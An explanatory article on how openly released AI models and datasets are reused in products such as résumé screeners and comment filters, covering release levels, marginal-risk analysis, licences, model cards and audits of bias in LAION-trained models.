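# Open release of pre-trained models and datasets, and the risks of their later use in hiring, content moderation and other services

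## How a published model or dataset becomes a product

Open release means publishing the trained parameters of an AI model, or a dataset, so that other people can download, run and change it. Firms, public bodies and hobbyists then build services on these downloads, such as software that ranks job applicants and filters that take down comments. The publisher is usually not involved in these services and often does not know that they exist. If a service treats people unfairly, the fault may lie in the published model or the data behind it, in a later change, or in the way an employer or a website used the result. It is hard to tell which, partly because each person involved sees only part of the process.

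Varshney, Keskar and Socher (2019), in *Pretrained AI Models*, compared published models with the Model T, which Ford built to carry passengers and which American farmers used to power washing machines, butter churns and wood saws. They argued that a producer may have one purpose in mind for a product but does not control how others use it.

### What pre-training produces

A language model is a program that takes a stretch of text and computes a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. It does this in many layers, each of which multiplies its input by large grids of numbers. These numbers, called weights, make up most of the model's parameters and start out random. In pre-training, the developer runs a very large amount of text through the model, much of it from the web, and at each position compares the computed probabilities with the token that followed.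 The penalty for each token is −log *p*, where *p* is the probability computed for the correct token, so it is near zero when *p* is close to 1 and grows as *p* falls. The training procedure then adjusts the weights slightly to lower the penalty.

The weights of a model trained on trillions of tokens encode statistical patterns in the text, including grammar, facts, and which first names tend to appear near which jobs. Nobody chose these associations, and people can't spot them by reading through the weights.

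A published model is a small set of files: the weights, a description of the layers, and code to run them. Most people download them from Hugging Face, which hosts more than three million public models and a million datasets, according to 凤凰网's *Hugging Face报告：中国模型领跑全球开源AI* (2026), a Chinese news summary of the platform's autumn report. One of the most popular models is Qwen3.8-27B, which the Chinese company Alibaba released in August 2026. The "27B" in its name means 27 billion parameters, which take up 54 gigabytes at two bytes each and fit on an ordinary laptop's disk. A downloaded copy is complete and keeps working if the publisher later withdraws the model.

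Many publishers train the model a little further before release so that it follows instructions and declines some requests. A product's base model is the published model that somebody builds the product on, whether or not it had this extra training.

A dataset is a collection of examples. Some datasets are raw text for pre-training, such as Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Others are much smaller and labelled, such as a hundred thousand comments, each marked by a person as abusive or not. A developer who trains a model on labelled data adopts the labellers' judgements, including any mistakes about what a joke or a dialect word means.

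### What "open" can cover

In the Harvard lecture *Open Language Models*, Lambert (2026) distinguishes open weights, which anyone can download and run, from open source, which adds the training data and code. Qwen, DeepSeek and Meta's Llama are released as open weights. OLMo, from the research institute Ai2, also includes its data and code. Nvidia's Nemotron models fall between the two because the company releases much of the data, but not all of it. Closed models such as Claude run on servers their makers control, and customers use them through an API, which takes in text and returns text.

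The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the Open Source Definition for software, has a stricter test for AI. The test requires the weights, the complete code for training and running the system, and a description of the training data detailed enough for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. All of these must come under terms that let anyone use, study, modify and share the system for any purpose, and many popular licences fall short. Few publishers release their data either. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) covers sixteen notable open releases and finds none that includes the data recipe, though it also describes a Swiss public consortium that released a national model with its weights, data and training code.

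The Open Source Initiative's *The Open Source AI Definition 1.0* does not require developers to release the training data. Schneier (2024), in *AI Industry is Trying to Subvert the Definition of “Open Source AI”*, argues that this makes the definition nonsensical, because a neural network's training data is its source code. The Initiative responds that people who modify a trained model do not necessarily work from its training data. This is true of a vendor, the firm that turns a base model into a product, because it can adapt the model to résumés using the weights without the original text. Schneier's objection is stronger for an auditor who wants to know why the model scores one kind of name lower. The Initiative acknowledges that auditors cannot replicate a model's development from the weights alone, which makes it harder to find when and where a bias was introduced. Most open releases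 today include enough for vendors to build a product but lack information that auditors need.

### Who publishes open-weight models, and who uses them

Chinese companies publish most of the leading open models. Fortune (2026) reported that Alibaba's Qwen family had more than 3 billion downloads in the six months to August 2026, against 418 million for Google's models and 227 million for Meta's in 2026. Download counts are a poor guide to use, since one automated system can fetch the same file thousands of times. The models that developers build on are better evidence. Of 1,845 models that South Korean accounts put on Hugging Face between January and August, 46.8 percent were built on a Qwen model (Ma, 2026, *Chinese AI models underpin nearly half of S.Korean developers' new releases*). Open models handled nearly a third of AI requests in June 2026 on Vercel, a platform for hosting web applications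 (龙, *占比达41%！中国开源模型下载量超越美国*).

The best open-weight models trail the best closed ones by some months. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures how long ago a publicly available closed model first reached each open model's score on a common index. On 3 December 2026, the gap was 93 days for Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese laboratory Moonshot, and 177 days for Amazon's Ergo, the strongest American model in the comparison. The research group Epoch AI puts the average lag since January at four months.

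This lag probably matters little for sorting résumés or comments, since many downloads are of models far from the frontier. Among models of known size on Hugging Face, those with fewer than a billion parameters account for 83 percent of all downloads to date, and those above 100 billion for 1 percent, according to 华尔街见闻's *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业”* (2026).

### Prompting and fine-tuning

Developers must fit a base model to its task, a step they call adaptation. The cheaper method is prompting, which leaves the model's weights unchanged. The vendor writes instructions in ordinary language, and perhaps a few worked examples, and sends them to the model with each new item. Prompting needs almost no data and only clear writing and basic programming skills.

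A résumé screener built on a published model also costs little to run. If the model writes a 200-token assessment of each of 10,000 résumés, it produces two million tokens. At the list prices given by 凤凰网, those would cost $8.80 from GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese firm Zhipu, and $100 from Anthropic's closed Claude Fable 5. Reading the résumés costs extra, and a firm that runs a downloaded model on its own machines pays for the machines instead. Either way, the total is small compared with a recruiter's wages. A vendor can build a working screener in an afternoon without testing it on anyone.

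To fine-tune a model, a developer changes its weights by continuing the training on examples of the task, such as comments labeled "abusive" or "acceptable". In one method Varshney and colleagues describe, the developer freezes the early layers, which pick up general features of the data, and retrains only the last few on the new task. Low-rank adaptation, now a common method, leaves each original grid of weights *W* unchanged and adds to it the product of two thin grids, *B* and *A*, so that the layer computes with *W* + *BA*. If *W* has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it holds about 16.8 million numbers. If *B* has eight columns and *A* has eight rows, the developer trains only 65,536 numbers, about 0.4 percent as many.

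Fine-tuning a small model is cheap in computing terms, since a few hours on one rented graphics processor can be enough. Labelling the data often costs more. If three people each judge 5,000 comments and spend ten seconds on each, they need about 42 hours in total. Fine-tuning also requires someone who can prepare data, run the training and notice when it has gone wrong. Srikumar, Chmielinski and Chang (2024) add in *Risk Mitigation Strategies for the Open Foundation Model Value Chain*, a report for the non-profit Partnership on AI, that fine-tuning can make a model safer or less safe. Developers need to run experiments to find out how much of the base model's bias remains afterwards.

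### Two products and the people around them

For example, a staffing-software firm might download a mid-sized open-weight model and run it on a rented server. The firm prompts the model with a job description and one résumé, and asks for a score from 1 to 10. It sells the tool to employers. A hospital group uses it to hire billing clerks and interviews everyone who scores 7 or more. The laboratory that released the model is the publisher, the software firm is the vendor, the hospital group is the deployer (the organisation that uses the product on people), and the applicant is the affected person.

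An online forum with two paid staff and many arguments to moderate might download a model with fewer than a billion parameters, fine-tune it on a public dataset of labelled comments, and hide any new comment that the resulting filter flags. The forum is then both vendor and deployer. It depends on two publishers, one for the model and one for the dataset, who may not know of each other. The affected people include members whose harmless comments are hidden and members who receive abuse that the filter missed.

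| Party | What it can see of the résumé screener | What it can see of the comment filter |
|---|---|---|
| Publisher | Download counts; neither the prompt nor any résumé | Download counts; neither the fine-tuned model nor the forum's comments |
| Vendor | Weights, prompt, résumés and scores; seldom who got the job | Weights, training labels, comments and flags |
| Deployer | Résumés, scores and hires; often neither the prompt nor the name of the base model | The same, since the forum is its own vendor |
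| Affected person | A rejection, or silence | A missing comment, perhaps with a notice |

If the publisher released only weights, it is the only party in the table that can see the pre-training text. Real chains are longer than these two. Srikumar and colleagues map separate roles for data providers, hosting services, model adapters and application developers, with one company often filling several. They place "AI subjects", such as medical patients, outside the chain.

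If the software firm had rented a closed model through its maker's API, every résumé would have passed through a channel that the maker controls. The maker could watch for certain uses and cut off a customer, which Srikumar and colleagues count as the main difference between closed and open models. This advantage may be smaller than it appears, because a company that provides models through a shared cloud may also have no access to the customer's data or purpose, as Varshney and colleagues observe. Because the software firm downloaded its model, it can keep one exact version for years and let an outside tester run it as often as necessary, whereas the maker of a closed model may change or retire it.

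### Two kinds of harm

Neither firm means any harm, and most of what can go wrong here is what Srikumar and colleagues call reckless use, which, unlike deliberate misuse, comes from misguided or uninformed action. The harm can take two forms. A harm of allocation occurs when a system withholds an opportunity or a resource, as when the applicant loses an interview or the member loses a place in the discussion. A harm of representation lies in how a system portrays people. If the screener also writes a short summary of each candidate and keeps describing women as supportive and men as decisive, it demeans the women even if every score is fair.

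One act can do both kinds of harm. A filter that hides the sentence "I am a gay man" silences its writer and also treats the word "gay" as an insult. The distinction matters mostly for measurement. A tester can count allocation decisions by group, but to identify demeaning summaries, the tester has only the text and must first decide what counts as demeaning.

### Counting unequal treatment

This section mainly uses three rates. The selection rate is the share of a group's applicants whom a screener advances. The true positive rate is the share of abusive comments that a filter flags, and the false positive rate is the share of harmless comments that it flags. The figures below are invented.

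| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 200 | 100 |
| Applicants passed on | 60 | 18 |
| **Selection rate** | **30%** | **18%** |
| Abusive comments | 50 | 50 |
| Abusive comments flagged | 40 | 40 |
| **True positive rate** | **80%** | **80%** |
| Harmless comments | 950 | 950 |
| Harmless comments flagged | 19 | 57 |
| **False positive rate** | **2%** | **6%** |

Group B's selection rate divided by group A's gives an impact ratio of 0.6. Under a US rule of thumb, a ratio below 0.8 is a warning sign. The comment filter catches abuse equally well in both groups, but it removes harmless comments from group B three times as often as from group A. Because harmless comments far outnumber abusive ones, a false positive rate of 6 percent is enough to make 57 of the 97 comments removed from group B harmless (59 percent). In group A, 19 of the 59 removed comments are harmless (32 percent).

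A forum can estimate both error rates by having people read a sample of comments, flagged and unflagged. An employer has a harder time, because it never learns how the applicants it turned away would have done. Selection rates avoid that problem, since they require only the applicants' groups and the list of who got through, but they mix two things together. If *q* is the share of a group's applicants who are qualified, then

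selection rate = (true positive rate × *q*) + (false positive rate × (1 − *q*)).

Suppose a screener advances 80 percent of qualified applicants and 10 percent of unqualified applicants in both group A and group B, and that half of group A is qualified but only a quarter of group B. The screener selects 45 percent of group A and 27.5 percent of group B, an impact ratio of 0.61, although its error rates are the same for both groups. The gap comes from the pool of applicants or from how "qualified" was defined.

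## Deciding what to release, and on what terms

A publisher's influence over how people will use a model is greatest before anyone else has a copy. It can keep the model private, rent out access or release the files, and it can attach conditions. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) sorts the options into six levels.

| Level | Example | What people outside the developer can do |
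|---|---|---|
| Fully closed | DeepMind's Gopher | Read what the developer publishes about it |
| Staged | OpenAI's GPT-2 | Use a small version at first and larger ones later |
| Hosted | Midjourney | Type in requests and look at the results |
| API | OpenAI's GPT-3 | Send requests from their own software, and sometimes fine-tune |
| Downloadable | Meta's OPT-175B | Run, inspect and change the weights |
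| Fully open | BigScience's BLOOM | Also study the training data and code |

The levels overlap more than the table shows. Staging affects when people get access, not how much they get. A developer can also limit hosted, API or download access to approved users, which Solaiman calls gating. A firm that wants to sell a résumé screener built on the model needs at least API access. Open release of a model covers the last two rows.

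Solaiman found that after 2019 large companies mostly moved toward more closed releases, while small organisations founded on openness published most of the fully open models. The pattern no longer holds for large companies, because Alibaba and other Chinese companies now publish most of the leading open-weight models.

### What changes once others have the weights

*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) lists five ways in which models with published weights differ from closed ones. More people can get them, people can customise them more freely, and anyone with suitable hardware can run them locally. But publishers cannot take them back or see how people use them.

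Suppose a researcher finds that a model gives lower scores to résumés that mention a women's college. The maker of a closed model can change it on its own servers, and every customer has the new version the next day. The publisher of an open-weight model can upload a corrected version and post a warning, but it has no list of the firms that use the old one, so some may never hear of the problem, and it cannot make any of them switch.

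A quick fix to a closed model also changes the scores at every employer that uses it, including any whose auditor has already finished testing, and nobody knows whether the audit's results still hold. Makers of closed models often sell dated versions that stay the same for a while, but they regularly retire old models, and Kapoor and colleagues say this has undermined the reproducibility of research. A vendor that keeps its downloaded copy of an open model unchanged avoids this problem, but it also keeps any fault that the auditor missed.

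When an organisation runs a model locally, fewer companies handle personal data. A résumé contains a home address and a work history, and sometimes hints about health or family. A hospital group that runs its screener on its own machines doesn't have to send this data to another company. But a vendor that runs a downloaded model on a rented cloud server still sends the résumés through other companies' machines. Some cloud companies specialise in hosting open models and know which model each customer runs, so Kapoor and colleagues think publishers may be able to arrange some monitoring with them.

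Outsiders who have a model's weights can inspect its internal activations, retrain it to correct a fault, and publish the corrected copy, which most APIs do not allow. They also need the training text to learn whether the model copied a bias from that text or amplified it. Releasing the weights does not ensure that anyone will do this work, and a corrected copy helps only the vendors who adopt it.

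When others can customise a model, its developer has less say over what behaviour is acceptable. A forum for people recovering from addiction may want a filter that allows frank talk about drugs, and it can train one on its own moderators' judgements. Another developer can remove a model's safeguards. Researchers have also weakened the safeguards of closed models where the maker offers fine-tuning.

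### Marginal risk, applied to résumé screening

It is still unclear whether publishing a model makes unfair hiring more common, because a vendor who could not download a model could rent one. Kapoor and colleagues propose measuring marginal risk, the risk that open release adds beyond what closed models and older technology already allow. They wrote their six-step framework for deliberate misuse, such as phishing and faked sexual images, but the steps also work for a screening tool that a vendor sells in good faith and never tests.

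The first step in the analysis is to identify the threat, including who causes it and with what resources. Here the threat is unintentional discrimination. A small software firm prompts a model to score résumés, does not compare the scores across groups, and sells the tool to employers who reject everyone below a cut-off.

The analyst then describes the risk that would exist without open models, which is considerable in hiring. Two well-known cases of biased hiring software involve models that the public could not download. Reuters reported in 2018 that Amazon had scrapped an internal recruiting tool biased against women, and Bloomberg reported in 2024 finding racial bias when it tested OpenAI's GPT as a recruiter. Four American civil-rights and policy groups, including the American Civil Liberties Union, cite both reports in *Coalition Comments to NTIA on Open-Source AI Systems* (2024).

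The third step is to consider existing defences. Discrimination law applies to an employer whichever kind of model it uses. The maker of a closed model can also monitor its use, but this is poorly suited to catching unfair hiring. Each request looks like ordinary office work, and a disparity appears only when somebody compares outcomes across groups. The maker usually can't make that comparison because it doesn't know which groups the applicants belong to or who got an interview. Kapoor and colleagues describe a similar difficulty in cybersecurity, where a maker cannot easily tell an attacker looking for software flaws from a defender doing the same.

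Only then does the analyst estimate what open models add. Let *N* be the number of applicants whom untested screeners score in a year, and *d* the share of them who lose an interview because of their group. Then

marginal risk = (*N* × *d* with open models available) − (*N* × *d* without them).

Suppose, using invented figures, that with open models available, untested screeners score a million applicants and *d* is 3 percent, so 30,000 people lose an interview. Without open models, most of the vendors would have rented closed ones and scored 900,000 applicants. If *d* stayed at 3 percent, 27,000 people would have lost an interview, so open release would account for only 3,000 cases, even if most of the screeners ran on downloaded models. If closed models had lowered *d* to 2 percent, open release would account for 12,000. The number therefore depends heavily on whether closed models treat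 applicants more fairly, which testers can measure.

It also depends on how many screeners exist only because of open release. Price probably matters little, since even the closed model in the earlier example costs about $100 for 10,000 written assessments. Confidentiality may matter more, because an employer that refuses to send résumés to an outside company might accept a screener that runs on its own server.

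The fifth step asks how easily people could defend against the added risk. Outsiders can test an open-weight model on a hundred thousand pairs of résumés without asking anyone's permission, and their results stay valid as long as the vendor keeps that version. Getting a correction to everyone who needs it is harder. The last step is to state the uncertainties and assumptions. The main assumption here is that vendors who rent a model are about as careless as vendors who download one. If so, and the two kinds of model are about equally biased, the marginal risk in résumé screening is small compared with the total harm.

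Kapoor and colleagues judged the marginal risk low for automated searches for software flaws, where attackers and defenders already had good tools. They judged it considerable for faked sexual images, because people can fine-tune an open image model to depict a particular person and run it on a laptop. Six of the seven earlier misuse studies they checked left the analysis incomplete. Their framework does not weigh risks against benefits, so even a reliable estimate of risk would not be enough to decide whether to release a model.

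### What the US government heard and concluded

The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), an agency of the US Commerce Department, used the same idea in 2024 when it assessed models with widely available weights. In *Societal Risks and Well-Being*, it concluded that these models add to the risk of sexual images of children and of non-consenting adults, but thought they might not make political deepfakes much worse, since people could already produce those with closed models.

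NTIA saw two ways open release could worsen discrimination. Developers can fine-tune away a model's safeguards against biased output, and they can build the model into systems that affect people's rights, with little oversight and no way to monitor the results. NTIA also listed better testing for bias among the benefits of open weights. It did not decide whether open models substantially change the risk of discrimination, and called for more research. The definition of marginal risk it took from Kapoor and colleagues may have made the question harder to answer, because it refers to "intentional misuse", a phrase that doesn't really fit an employer who buys an untested screening tool.

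The civil-rights coalition had sent NTIA its comments in March of that year. In housing, it described tenant-screening software that attaches criminal or eviction records to the wrong person because the names are similar, and a chatbot that systematically turned away families who paid with housing vouchers. A housing charity had sued over the chatbot and settled. In hiring, the coalition warned that language models can favour men and mark down racial minorities and people who were the first in their family to go to college, and that disabled applicants may be unable to complete game-based personality tests.

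The coalition argued that open and closed models raise the same concerns in hiring. It wanted employers and vendors to audit their systems in either case, and it opposed any broad exemption for open AI. It was more cautious about duties for publishers, and thought lawmakers should fit those duties to the publisher's role.

It supported openness largely because openness helps auditors. One of its examples is PATTERN, a tool that US federal prisons use to predict whether a prisoner will reoffend. The developers had trained it on records of rearrest and return to custody, which partly reflect where and whom the police choose to arrest. Auditors could hardly have discovered this from the weights alone, without knowing what the data recorded.

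Since then, much of the American debate has moved to the most capable models. *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review* (Hess, 2026) reported in August 2026 that the Trump administration's voluntary safety review of frontier models exempts open-weight models from US companies. The administration has not published the framework, and *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) lists what it covers as an open question. Whatever it covers, such a review would do little for job applicants, because most downloads are of models far from the frontier.

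Other proposals would restrict the weights themselves. Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls can still work after publication, but only at certain chokepoints. Meyers (2026) asks in *Where the Weight Lies* whether a government could implement a ban at all. Industry has begun to lobby against restrictions. Dille (2026) reported on 2 December, in *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models*, that the Business Software Alliance had appealed to lawmakers. The group says that open-weight models lower costs across industries.

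### Staged and gated release

OpenAI released GPT-2 in four sizes over nine months in 2019, starting with the smallest, and used the time to study possible harms with outside partners. The model card, a description published with the files, advised against using GPT-2 in systems that interact with people unless the deployer first studied the biases relevant to the intended use. A vendor of résumé-screening software ought to carry out such a study, but OpenAI had no means of checking whether any deployer did, and it had no version left to withhold after releasing the largest.

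Staging therefore provides extra time, but sometimes not much. In 2022 Stability AI offered its image generator Stable Diffusion as a hosted service before releasing the weights, and somebody leaked them after 12 days. Solaiman writes that substantial research on a model's social effects takes weeks, months and sometimes years. Commercial publishers may not want to wait that long now that the best open-weight model trails the closed ones by about three months.

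A publisher that gates its downloads can ask people who they are and what they plan to do, and refuse some of them, but it cannot control what an approved user does with the file. Meta limited the first LLaMA model to approved researchers in early 2023, but within weeks the weights were circulating publicly online. Solaiman calls gating unreliable for downloads but still sees some value in it because it hinders casual users.

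A hosting platform can restrict access to a model even when its publisher does not want it to, as Hugging Face did with GPT-4chan. In 2022 Yannic Kilcher, who makes videos about machine learning, created GPT-4chan by fine-tuning the open model GPT-J on posts from the "Politically Incorrect" board of the forum 4chan. He let the model post messages on the board and uploaded it to Hugging Face. The platform restricted access and eventually blocked downloads, but this did not affect existing copies. EleutherAI, which had published GPT-J with its code and training data, had no technical means to intervene.

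### What a licence can and cannot enforce

A permissive licence, such as MIT or Apache 2.0, lets anyone use, change and sell a model, and mainly requires them to keep the copyright and licence notices. MIT and Apache 2.0 account for more than 60 percent of the licences that publishers report on Hugging Face (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025, *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*). Vendors like these licences because the terms are short and familiar. A publisher that chooses one can still warn against using the model for hiring, but the licence gives it no grounds to object if a vendor ignores the warning.

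Other publishers write restrictions on use into the licence. BigScience, a research collaboration of more than a thousand people, released its language model BLOOM under a Responsible AI Licence, or RAIL. The licence prohibits, among other uses, those that discriminate against people on the basis of legally protected characteristics, intentionally or in effect. Anyone who passes on the model or a modified version must impose the same restrictions. Meta's acceptable-use policy for Llama 3 bans discrimination in employment, credit and housing. Google's terms for Gemma, as Laufer and colleagues quoted them in 2025, require anyone who shares the model or a derivative to include a copy of the agreement.

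A vendor that breaks such terms may lose its right to use the model, and the publisher can sue. But the publisher has to discover the breach first, and it sees neither the prompt nor the scores. A rejected applicant who suspects discrimination is not a party to the licence and probably does not know which base model the screener uses. Kapoor and colleagues add that malicious users can ignore the restrictions. The terms are more likely to work on a careless but law-abiding vendor, whose lawyer may read them and ask whether anyone has tested the product for discrimination.

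The name of a licence does not always show what it allows. RedMonk's *hugging face licensing* (2026) notes that some Kimi and Mistral models come under a "Modified MIT License" whose changes make it neither MIT nor open source. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) finds that licences with acceptable-use policies have been replacing unrestricted ones as a share of downloads. This is compatible with the 60 percent in Laufer and colleagues' count, which counts each model once, however often it is downloaded.

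### What model cards tell a vendor about bias

Whatever the licence, the model card is the publisher's main chance to warn people. A full card describes what the model is for, what data it was trained on, how well it performed in tests and where it fails. Kapoor and colleagues recommend that publishers also state which safety practices they have carried out and which they leave to downstream firms.

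Many models have no card. *Studying AI Act Mentions* (Mojica-Hanke, Aigbovbiosa-Igbinovia and Herbold, 2026) found one for 66.4 percent of about three million models on Hugging Face, counting any file with the right name, however little it contained. Cards that discuss bias are rarer. *How do Hugging Face Models Document Datasets, Bias, and Licenses?* (Pepe, Nardone and colleagues, 2024) examined the cards of 389 of the most downloaded models in each field, using data from February 2023. Only 72, or 18 percent, described possible bias. The share was slightly higher among language models, at 22 percent (55 of 249).

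Some of those warnings were specific enough to act on. One was in the card for a classifier that judges whether a sentence is positive or negative. According to the card, the model gave the sentence "This film was filmed in COUNTRY" a 0.89 probability of being positive when the country was France and 0.08 when it was Afghanistan. A forum owner could repeat that test in a few minutes with other countries, or with religions.

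Figures from more recent studies vary widely, mostly because the studies count different things. Of 100 cards in *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025), about 60 percent covered bias and fairness, though often superficially. A keyword search of 18 popular cards in *Learning From the Best* (2026) found sections on intended use, limitations, risks or misuse in 12. *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness* (Erfan, Ryan and Rahman, 2026) used an automatic tool to check 97,940 models with more than 100 downloads each, and found that the fields for limitations and responsible use were often thin or missing. The tool may miss warnings written in ordinary paragraphs, so an empty field does not prove that the card has no warning. A vendor who picks a famous model will probably find some mention of its limits, but cannot count on finding measurements.

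Publishers may have a commercial reason to document their models better. *What's documented in AI?* (2024) reports that weekly downloads tended to rise after its researchers added detailed cards to 42 popular models with little or no documentation, although the correlation was moderate. Publishers surveyed for *When Model Release Meets Model Reuse* (Ajibode, Ben Sghaier and colleagues, 2026) blamed gaps in their documentation on time pressure and technical complexity. Mojica-Hanke and colleagues found that cards rarely mention the European Union's AI Act, and that those claiming compliance tend to state who is responsible rather than how they comply.

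### What gets lost when people build on a model

Vendors often build on someone else's adaptation of a model rather than the original, and by then both the licence terms and the warnings may have changed. Laufer and colleagues studied 1.86 million models on Hugging Face, using the tags that link an adapted model to its parent, and found that the licence changed in 15 percent of 320,065 parent-child pairs. The changes tended to be from restrictive terms, such as those for Gemma and Llama, to permissive or share-alike licences. Republishing a restricted model under Apache 2.0 does not cancel the original terms, but the next user has little reason to suspect that they exist.

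An adapted model's card is also about half as long as its parent's on average, and around 30 percent of derivative models have cards containing the words "automatically generated" or "generated automatically". A short card may do no harm if it links to a good one, but the vendor then has to follow the link and work out which of the parent's warnings still apply after fine-tuning.

Even more licence terms are lost when developers build a model into an application. In *Don't Trust the Label*, Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2026) traced 232,270 chains, each running from a dataset to a model on Hugging Face and then to an application on the code-sharing site GitHub. Permissive licences were kept along the whole chain in 95.1 percent of cases. Licences written for machine learning, such as RAIL and Llama's terms, were kept from model to application in only 4.2 percent. StarCoder, a code-writing model,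 has such a licence, but 314 of the 321 applications that used it and declared a licence declared a different kind. An earlier study, *From Hugging Face to GitHub* (2025), put the retention rate for machine-learning licences at 0.4 percent.

These figures probably overstate how often developers break the rules. Jewitt and colleagues compared licence labels rather than legal texts, and an application's label may describe only its own code, with the model's terms in a separate file. Their sample also covers popular models whose publishers declare the training data, which is true of only about 7 percent of models on Hugging Face. Still, someone who reads only the application's label will usually not learn that the base model's terms ban certain uses.

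Ajibode and colleagues surveyed 50 publishers and 95 developers who re-use models, and found that only 27.9 percent of the publishers and 31.4 percent of the re-users trace a model's ancestry beyond its immediate parent. Fewer than one in ten of the people invited took part, and those who did may be more careful than most. For many products, checking the immediate parent is enough. *Economies of Open Intelligence* reports that only 7 percent of downloads go to models that have been adapted two or more times.

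Even a developer who traces a model back to its publisher may find it doubtful that the publisher had the right to license it on the stated terms. Jewitt and colleagues found the model all-MiniLM-L6-v2, which turns sentences into lists of numbers so that software can compare their meanings, in 1,656 applications. It is labelled with an Apache 2.0 licence, and its model card lists 21 training datasets. Nine have no declared licence, which by default leaves all rights with whoever made them, and three require anyone who builds on them to keep the same terms.

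## Checking a public dataset before building on it

A vendor that wanted to know what all-MiniLM-L6-v2 had learned would have to examine all 21 datasets on its model card. Few vendors need to do that much work, but anyone who builds on a published model depends on other people's data, much of it public. Public data can enter a product as pre-training text, as labelled examples for fine-tuning, or as the test set the vendor uses to evaluate the result.

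### How a fault shows at each point

Faults in pre-training text are the hardest to trace. If a model gives lower scores to résumés that list a women's college, it learned that association from many documents, and the same association can affect any product built on the model. The product's vendor usually can't search the pre-training text.

Labelled examples are easier to check. If labellers marked harmless sentences containing the word "gay" as abusive, a forum filter fine-tuned on those labels will probably hide such sentences. The forum's owner can search the dataset for the word and read the labels in an afternoon, though the base model may have learned the same association during pre-training.

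A bad test set doesn't change the product, but it makes the product look better than it is. The filter in the earlier example wrongly flags 2 percent of harmless comments from group A and 6 percent from group B. If the test set has 950 harmless comments from group A and 50 from group B, the filter flags 19 and 3 of them, and its overall false positive rate is only 2.2 percent. Splitting the result by group doesn't help much, because 3 flags out of 50 are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 2 to 16 percent. With 60 flags out of 1,000 harmless comments from group B, the range would be about 5 to 8 percent.

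Wrong labels in the test set are worse, because collecting more comments doesn't fix them. Developers often hold back part of a labelled dataset for testing, so the same people have labelled both parts. If the labellers mistook a certain kind of joke for abuse, the filter learns to flag it and the test counts those flags as correct. Similarly, if a vendor tests a résumé screener against past recruiters' decisions, a screener that learned the same prejudices from its pre-training text will match their decisions and score well.

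Researchers released Labeled Faces in the Wild, a set of photographs, in 2007 to measure how well software could tell whether two photographs show the same person. *Mitigating Dataset Harms Requires Stewardship* (Peng, Mathur and Narayanan, 2021) reports that the best accuracy rose from 84.5 percent in 2010 to 99.9 percent, and that companies began to advertise their scores, which was not the dataset's original purpose. Commercial results made up 3 of the 38 on the dataset's website from before 2014 and 41 of the 49 from after 2016. A disclaimer added to the website in 2019 warns against using the dataset to conclude that a product is fit for commercial use, partly because it covers many demographic groups poorly. A score of 99.9 percent is therefore little evidence of how accurate the software is for people in those groups.

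### Measuring hate in LAION's captions

The most thorough public audits are of image datasets from LAION, a German non-profit. Each entry pairs an image's web address with its alt-text, the short description that a web page supplies for people who can't see the image. LAION took these pairs from Common Crawl and kept those whose text matched the image closely enough, as scored by OpenAI's CLIP model. LAION-400M has about 400 million pairs. LAION-5B, released in 2022, has 5.8 billion, including 2.32 billion in its English subset, LAION-2B-en.

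Birhane, Prabhu and colleagues (2023), in *Into the LAION's Den*, asked whether the larger dataset contained proportionally more hateful text. They drew 100,000 captions from each of the files that make up the two datasets, which gave them 3.2 million captions from LAION-400M and 12.8 million from LAION-2B-en. They then ran the captions through pysentimiento, an open-source classifier that gives each text three scores between 0 and 1, for hateful, targeted and aggressive speech. Their measure, the hate content rate, is

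hate content rate = 100 × (captions with any score above 0.5) ÷ (captions checked).

The rate was 0.298 percent of captions for LAION-400M and 0.344 percent for LAION-2B-en. These central estimates differ by 15 percent. The paper reports a more cautious increase of nearly 12 percent because it compares the top of the margin of error for the smaller dataset with the bottom of the margin for the larger one. If the sample is representative, LAION-2B-en contains about 8 million such captions.

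The classifier makes mistakes, such as giving a partisan headline about immigrants and tax rises a hate score of 0.90. Nobody had studied how well it handles different varieties of English. Comparing the datasets is therefore more reliable than using either rate alone, provided the classifier errs about equally often on both. The auditors suggest two reasons for the increase but did not test either. LAION had loosened its matching threshold from 0.3 to 0.28, and it may have drawn on lower-quality parts of Common Crawl.

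LAION also published a score for how likely each image was to be sexually explicit or otherwise unsafe. After the auditors removed every image-caption pair that scored above the recommended cut-off, the classifier still rated 0.24 percent of the remaining captions as hateful, including violent descriptions of women attached to inoffensive pictures. A developer who sees a "safe" tag on a dataset should find out what the publisher measured.

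### What models trained on the data did with photographs

Hateful captions in a dataset matter to a vendor only if they affect the model trained on it. CLIP and its open imitations convert images and captions into lists of numbers, then pick the caption whose numbers best match those of the image. The OpenCLIP project published models with the same design trained on LAION-400M and on LAION-2B-en, so researchers could compare the effects of the two datasets.

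In *On Hate Scaling Laws for Data-Swamps*, Birhane, Prabhu and colleagues (2023) used photographs of 597 people who had consented and been paid. All wore the same grey T-shirt and had a neutral expression. For each photograph, the model chose among eight captions, such as "a photo of a criminal", each with a different label: human being, animal, gorilla, chimpanzee, orangutan, thief, criminal or suspicious person. The table gives the results for the largest design, with OpenAI's own CLIP for comparison. ImageNet is a standard object-recognition test.

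| Training data | ImageNet accuracy | All faces labelled "human being" | Black men labelled "criminal" | Black women labelled "criminal" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's undisclosed 400 million pairs | 75.3% | 13.4% | 20.4% | 22.1% |
| LAION-400M | 73.9% | 18.6% | 14.0% | 21.2% |
| LAION-2B-en | 75.4% | 9.4% | 77.4% | 41.3% |

A developer who looked only at ImageNet accuracy would have chosen the last model.

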